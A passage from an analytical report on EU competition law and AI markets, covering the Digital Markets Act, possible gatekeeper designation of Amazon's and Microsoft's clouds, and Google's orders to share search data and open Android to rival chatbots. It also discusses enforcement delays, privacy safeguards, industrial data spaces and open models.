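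An agent could also favour whichever hotel pays its owner the most. Owners with few products of their own, such as OpenAI, may find this more tempting than self-preferencing. The DMA requires gatekeepers to rank offers on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions, a rule that might cover such payments. For agents, this rule seems at least as important as a clearer ban on self-preferencing.

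### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The DMA lists cloud computing as a core platform service, but by April 2026 the European Commission had not designated any cloud service. The thresholds for designation suit services with millions of visible consumers, but someone who opens a bank's app does not know whose servers it runs on and has no contract with the cloud provider. The Expert Commission therefore recommended designating cloud services on qualitative grounds.

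The European Commission had already announced in *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025) that it would examine whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers despite not meeting the DMA's thresholds. A further investigation concerns whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing at all.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their cloud services, AWS and Azure, should be designated as gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes them as an important gateway between businesses and their customers. According to *European Commission preliminarily finds AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers*, from the Chinese news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), the Commission pointed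 to lock-in and high switching costs. It also found that AI tools had become a deciding factor when companies choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure kept much of the growth from AI within their ecosystems. This is close to Podszun's argument about the cloud.

Both companies objected, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *EU to introduce strict rules for Microsoft and Amazon cloud services* (2026). AWS warned of less investment and innovation in Europe. Microsoft complained that the investigation left out Google's cloud and Gemini. Podszun and his co-authors partly agree with Microsoft and suggest that the European Commission could also investigate Google's cloud. Google's cloud is smaller than the other two, but Google also makes its own chips and models, so leaving it out would be hard to justify for long.

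If designated, the cloud providers would face limits on self-preferencing and duties on interoperability and data portability, Foo reported for Reuters. They could also no longer use their business customers' data to compete with those customers. A software company that develops its product on Azure, for instance, would have some protection against Microsoft using what it learns there to build a rival product. Podszun and his co-authors think the EU will have to tailor several other duties to the cloud, including the bans on tying and self-preferencing. The deadline for the investigation into the DMA's duties is May 2027.

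The European Commission aimed to decide by 18 November 2026 whether to name AWS and Azure gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In early October, a decision was in draft and planned for November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. By 6 December the Commission had named neither, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), but two unnamed sources told Reuters that it would. Once named, the companies would have six months to comply, so customers would not see the effects until mid-2027 at the earliest.

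### Why the DMA is slow

The delay is consistent with the enforcement record described in the commentary. The European Commission should try to finish proceedings against gatekeepers that break the rules within 12 months. The three it had closed by April 2026 each took about 13 months, slightly over the target. One ended without a finding against Apple, and the other two led to fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Two proceedings against Alphabet had by then been running for more than 25 months, and another against Apple for more than 22.

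Thirteen months is still much better than the seven years the European Commission needed in Google Shopping. The long cases are more worrying because AI products change a lot in two years. Podszun and his co-authors warn that such delays could undermine the DMA.

They blame the imbalance of resources. A few officials face large legal teams, which can flood them with documents and economic studies, a tactic known as "spamming the regulator". Companies should therefore have to write shorter submissions, and the European Commission should have more freedom to reject evidence. Courts should accept that officials cannot prove as much in 12 months as in seven years, and should also decide faster.

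These proposals would save time, though page limits are easier to defend than a lower standard of proof. But a gatekeeper that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and courts will rightly hesitate to confirm such a fine if officials have refused to look at relevant evidence. If a court annuls the decision, the European Commission may have to start again.

More staff would help without weakening anyone's rights. The Netherlands sends officials to Brussels to work on the DMA, and Podszun and his co-authors want Germany to do the same. They also object that the European Commission, a political body, decides these cases. They were alarmed by an idea, raised in April 2026, to give American institutions a say in European digital policy through a joint body. Germany had argued for letting national authorities enforce the DMA too, and they think events have proved it right.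 National enforcement is their most convincing remedy, because it would add both staff and independence. It matters more if the EU also wants to supervise chatbots and clouds, since each new designation means more work for the same officials.

### Section 19a and the WhatsApp case

Until the DMA is adapted to AI, Podszun hopes that the Bundeskartellamt will fill some of the gaps. It designated Microsoft under Section 19a in September 2024, for five years. At that time, the DMA covered only two Microsoft products, Windows and LinkedIn. Section 19a also covers Office and the Copilot assistant bundled with it. If Microsoft used the bundle to shut out other assistants, the Bundeskartellamt could prohibit this without waiting for a change in the law. Section 19a's ban on self-preferencing is also broader than the DMA's.

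Using Section 19a is faster than amending the DMA, but Podszun and his co-authors concede that the authority has not yet used it specifically to open up AI markets. They also say that how far it applies alongside the DMA is "not exactly a trivial question", and the DMA limits the extra duties that member states may impose on gatekeepers. A prohibition under Section 19a would apply only to Germany.

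The European Commission has acted faster under ordinary competition law in at least one case. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business interface to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, leaving Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. WhatsApp was already subject to the DMA, but the DMA's duty to open messaging services benefits rival messengers, not chatbots. The Commission therefore opened a case under Article 102 in December 2025.

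In February 2026, the European Commission announced that it intended to order Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp while the investigation continued. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an abuse for such an interim order, but it must show an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. In March, Meta offered to let other chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a fee. The threat of an order had led Meta to make this offer within three months, much faster than any completed DMA proceeding. But too high a fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban, so the Commission still faced the question of what Meta may charge.

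## Would access to data, computing power and models open the market?

Under an access remedy, a company that controls something its rivals need must let them use it on fair terms. Meta's offer to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp is an example. Podszun and his co-authors want more such duties for data and for the functions of phones and clouds. They also want Europe to build up its own supply of data and software.

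Access can help a rival chatbot find better information and work properly on a phone. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to provide access for both purposes. But a rival also needs computing power and a good foundation model, which neither order covers.

### When a dominant company must share

Article 102 rarely obliges a dominant company to share what it owns. The EU's Court of Justice set the usual test in 1998, in a case brought by Oscar Bronner, publisher of the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*. Bronner wanted the much larger Mediaprint group to include *Der Standard* in its home-delivery network. The Court held that a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. Lawyers call an input that passes this test an essential facility. Bronner lost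 because publishers can also sell newspapers by post and at kiosks. His paper was too small to support a second delivery network, but the Court did not consider that enough to make Mediaprint's network indispensable.

Training data would seldom pass this test. To get access to YouTube's videos, for example, a developer would have to show that nobody could build a competing model without them, but several companies without a video platform have built leading models. A foundation model would be even less likely to pass, because developers can choose from several good ones. If the input is under copyright, the developer would normally also have to show that the refusal prevents a new product for which there is demand.

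The Court relaxed the test in February 2025. Google had refused to make an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court ruled that access need not be indispensable if a dominant company developed its platform for others to use as well. Google could then refuse only for good reasons, such as security, though it could ask for appropriate payment. The judgment might help an app maker that a dominant chatbot shuts out, but it does little for a developer who wants data that Google or Meta collected for its own use.

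German law goes further, because a business that depends on another company's data may be able to demand access for a fee, even if that company does not dominate the market. The commentary mentions only in passing this rule, which avoids the hardest parts of the Bronner test. Each refusal would still require a separate case, with the risk of delays like those in Google Shopping.

### Access duties in the DMA

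Under the DMA, nobody has to prove that an input is indispensable. In their commentary for the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, Podszun and his co-authors would use or extend four of its rules:

| Rule | What gatekeepers must do now | Use or change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search data, Article 6(11) | Share data on searches and clicks with rival search engines | Add data from virtual assistants and users' feedback on AI models |
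| Portability, Article 6(9) | Let users take their data elsewhere | Help customers adapt another language model with their own data, and switch clouds free of charge |
| Interoperability, Article 6(7) | Open functions of operating systems and assistants to rivals | Adapt the duty to cloud services |
| Combining personal data, Article 5(2) | Obtain users' consent first | Prevent training on data pooled across services |

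The Digital Markets Act's restriction on combining data may not prevent companies from pooling data to train AI. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In the court's provisional view, Meta was not combining data in the Act's sense, because it did not link information about the same person across the two services. If other courts agree, the EU would have to change the rule to prevent such pooling.

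A stricter rule would also have a drawback. Google, Meta and Microsoft supply many of the AI products that Europeans use, and an assistant is less helpful if it cannot combine a person's mail, calendar and searches. The present rule lets users decide whether to allow this, which seems better than a general ban.

### The two orders against Google

Google has offered its search data to rivals since March 2024, but hardly anyone bought it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a dataset that arrived quarterly and was on average four and a half months old. Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data. Google also excluded AI chatbots.

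The European Commission overruled Google on all these points. According to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), chatbots that search the web are eligible, and Google must start sharing in January 2027. The data may be as little as seven days old, and each recipient can have access for up to five years. Google may charge for the additional cost of providing the data and a limited return on the capital this requires, but normally not for the data's commercial value.

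The other order concerns Android, which about 60% of mobile users in Europe use. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on Android list 11 functions that Google must open to rival AI services free of charge, most of them by August 2027. Until now, some of the most useful functions have been available almost exclusively to Gemini. Whenever Google adds to one of these functions for its own services, it must offer rivals the addition at the same time.

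Google may restrict five sensitive functions to apps that meet privacy and security standards, and independent experts take part in certifying those apps. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) points out that this gives Google back some of the discretion the draft had taken away. Google must assess each application within four weeks, which at least limits how long it can delay a competitor.

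### What a rival chatbot would receive

A European start-up whose chatbot searches the web before it answers needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU to qualify for Google's search data. It must also have offered a search service there for two years or, if the company is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. A three-year-old company that launched its search service last year would meet neither condition. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* criticises the capital requirement because it shuts out technically excellent newcomers with little money. Access to search data therefore helps companies already in the market more than those trying to enter.

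If the start-up qualifies and passes an independent audit, a typical record it receives might include a German-language search for a night train to Vienna, made on a phone in a certain region, the pages Google listed, and the one the person opened. From millions of such records, the start-up could learn which pages people find useful and improve the part of its system that fetches sources.

However, it may not use the records to train a general-purpose AI model. The chatbot might find a better timetable, but its underlying model would not get better at writing or reasoning. Podszun and his co-authors go further and propose sharing feedback data so that rivals can train better models.

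On an Android phone, the start-up's customers could wake the chatbot by voice, let it read the screen and have it order groceries in the background. The chatbot could also use Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone, on the same terms as Google's own services. This access is the closest either order comes to opening a foundation model, but Gemini Nano is too small to replace the large models in data centres.

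The start-up would still have to build its own index of the web or pay for someone else's, because Google does not have to share its search technology. It would also need GPUs and a competitive large model, and it would have to persuade people to install its app, since phone makers may still sell the default position to another company.

OpenAI is better placed to benefit because it already has the users, the engineers and a leading model. The European Commission allows Google to ask for an additional margin from search services large enough to meet the DMA's gatekeeper thresholds, which might include ChatGPT. But the order, which is meant to help Google's rivals, may still mostly help the largest of them.

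### Privacy

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, objected that "Europeans' private searches would be exposed to unfamiliar companies", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). Google has an obvious interest in this argument, but it isn't a pretext. In 2006 AOL published search logs without names, and journalists identified some of the users from the searches each had made.

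The European Commission tightened its draft. Each user must now share the same location, device type and language with at least 999 others, up from 49 in the draft. Google must remove the exact time of a search and may link no more than three successive searches by the same person. It must also delete queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as names or addresses. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data.

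Wolters Kluwer welcomes these changes but doubts that they meet the GDPR's standard for anonymous data. A query can consist entirely of common words and still be unique. The rules also protect only the person searching. If someone looks up a neighbour, the neighbour's data can remain in the set, and the GDPR still applies to it.

Smaller search engines most need help with unusual queries, because they receive too few to learn from. These queries are also the most likely to reveal who typed them. Anonymising search data to protect people always makes it less useful, and Google's earlier method made it almost useless.

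This conflict would be worse if the EU extended the duty to chatbots, as Podszun proposes. People describe illnesses, quarrels and business plans to chatbots at length. A filter that removes long messages and rare terms would leave little of such a conversation, while a weaker filter would expose a great deal. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned in comments on the draft that its approach might not transfer easily to other cases. Starting with simple signals, such as whether a user approved of an answer, would be safer, but developers would learn much less from them without the conversation.

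### Will Google cooperate, and will anyone still invest?

Google must share its data with competitors at a price that covers little more than its costs, so it has less reason to want customers than a company that licenses a patent. Regulators worry that a patent licensor will charge too much, but Wolters Kluwer concludes that Google has every incentive to delay sharing or make the data less useful. Wolters Kluwer also criticises the order for offering no temporary access while the parties settle the price.

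The supervision also has a gap. Recipients face an audit before they get any data, another within six months and at least one a year after that. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, has asked who checks the figures Google reports about its costs and filters (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). An independent audit of Google would be a modest addition, and the European Commission has promised to review the measures every two years anyway.

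Google has challenged both orders at the EU's General Court, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports. It raises privacy and security concerns and argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order.

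The orders are unlikely to discourage investment much. Google collects click data as a by-product of running its search engine, and it is unlikely to stop improving that engine because rivals can see some of the data. The five-year limit gives recipients a reason to develop their own technology instead of relying on Google's data. A duty to license foundation models at cost would discourage investment more, because a developer that had to hand over each new model would have less reason to pay for the next one. Podszun and his co-authors do not include such a duty in their proposals for the DMA.

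### Is data really the barrier?

OpenAI's success is the best argument against making data access a priority. It had no search engine, social network or phone operating system when it released ChatGPT, and it still overtook companies that had all three. Data also differ from a newspaper's delivery network because many developers can use the same text at once. DeepSeek's use of machine-generated samples suggests that some developers can generate part of the data they lack.

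This argument is convincing for training a general model but weaker for search. In April 2025 Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified in the American antitrust case against Google that OpenAI had asked to use Google's search technology and been refused. If even OpenAI could not easily build a substitute, a small company has little chance. The European Commission has therefore chosen a sensible place to start, but Podszun's broader claim that data access would considerably improve the position of independent model developers needs more evidence.

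### Who may use human-made content?

Articles, videos and posts by people pose a different problem, because the companies that hold them often did not create them. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an Article 102 case on Google's use of such material for AI. It is examining whether publishers can keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without losing their place in its search results. It is also examining YouTube, where creators must let Google use their videos for AI training while Google forbids rival developers to train on them.

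If Google has to pay publishers or let them refuse the use of their work, that work will be better protected, but other developers could find it harder to get data. They may face the same prices with much less money, as they already do with licensing deals like the one between News Corp and OpenAI. An exclusive licence would be worse for them, because they could not buy the material at any price. Competition authorities could require dominant AI companies to sign only non-exclusive licences, which would leave publishers free to sell to several developers.

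The YouTube complaint is closer to Podszun's concern about material that competitors cannot collect. But opening YouTube to every developer would require settling whether the creators agree and who pays them, which the Expert Commission's report does not do. The commentary treats the use of copyrighted works without consent as a separate matter and notes that the courts are dealing with it. That is understandable for a report on competition law, but it leaves out the rules that largely determine what human-made data will cost.

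### Pooling Europe's industrial data

The Expert Commission expects more from data that the large platforms do not have. It regards industrial expertise as Europe's decisive advantage and recommends "data spaces" in which companies can share what their machines, vehicles and laboratories record. The data stay on each company's systems. A catalogue lists what is available, and software called a connector gives others access on the owner's terms. Germany's Mobility Data Space, for example, offers data from carmakers, transport companies and public authorities. A haulier could use them to plan routes or predict traffic jams.

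So far, companies have been reluctant to share data. In a 2025 survey by the German industry association Bitkom, 54% of companies neither supplied data to others nor obtained any from them. The International Data Spaces Association, which develops the technical standards that the Expert Commission recommends, believes that complexity and cost effectively exclude 95% of small and medium-sized companies.

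The Expert Commission proposes a "data for data" rule, under which anyone who wants to benefit from a data space must also contribute to it. It also suggests that recipients of public funding could have to supply data in return, and it wants the state to contribute large amounts of its own data. "Data for data" would discourage free-riding, but it suits established manufacturers better than start-ups, which may have a good idea but no data. The Expert Commission asks for lower entry barriers for small companies, but it should also let them contribute something other than data, such as money or an improved model.

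Podszun and his co-authors insist that gatekeepers must not use data spaces to get around the Data Act, which already bars them from receiving certain data from connected devices. They also want to exclude companies that would create value outside the EU. The first rule protects competition because it keeps the strongest companies from adding to their lead. But excluding companies because they would create value elsewhere is industrial policy, and it could deprive a German manufacturer of the best available partner.

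Sharing can also reduce competition between participants. Rivals who see each other's costs or production plans may stop competing hard, and authorities can fine them for such exchanges. Podszun and his co-authors acknowledge that the law has not resolved this conflict and expect data spaces to need close coordination with the authorities. The best justification for pooling is that it lets companies enter a market they could not enter alone. That justification is much weaker where the companies already compete successfully.

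### Computing power and open models

Many users can share the same data at once, but a GPU's owner cannot use it while it runs a rival's model. A duty to give rivals access to computing power would therefore mean rationing, and an authority would have to decide whose training run comes first. Making it easier to switch between cloud providers avoids this problem but does not add capacity.

Public programmes add some computing capacity. The EU gives start-ups and small companies access to its supercomputers through a programme called AI Factories. In 2025 it also announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, ten times as many as in Telekom's data centre. Small companies would benefit if they got a guaranteed share at predictable prices. If the chips came from Nvidia, Europe would depend less on American clouds but would still depend on an American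 chip maker.

To reduce dependence, the Expert Commission also wants public bodies to prefer open-source software if it works as well as the alternatives, is economical and has a broad community behind it. The federal administration spent more than €480 million on Microsoft products in 2025, over 75% more than two years earlier. Only about 0.5% of federal software spending goes to open source. Schleswig-Holstein, which is moving its whole administration to open source, reports saving €15 million in licence fees and has invested €9 million in the change.

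For AI models, "open" can mean several things. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, disagrees. That definition requires the code, the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and detailed information about the training data, but not always the data themselves, although Podszun and his co-authors write that it requires full access to them. Companies can run and adapt a model that doesn't meet the definition if its licence allows this. But they may be unable to reproduce it, so they depend on its developer for the next version.

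Most of the commentary's practical evidence for open source comes from office software, which is a limited guide to AI. An authority that replaces Microsoft Office with LibreOffice can usually keep its computers, but one that replaces ChatGPT with an open model still has to pay for GPUs, possibly rented from Microsoft.
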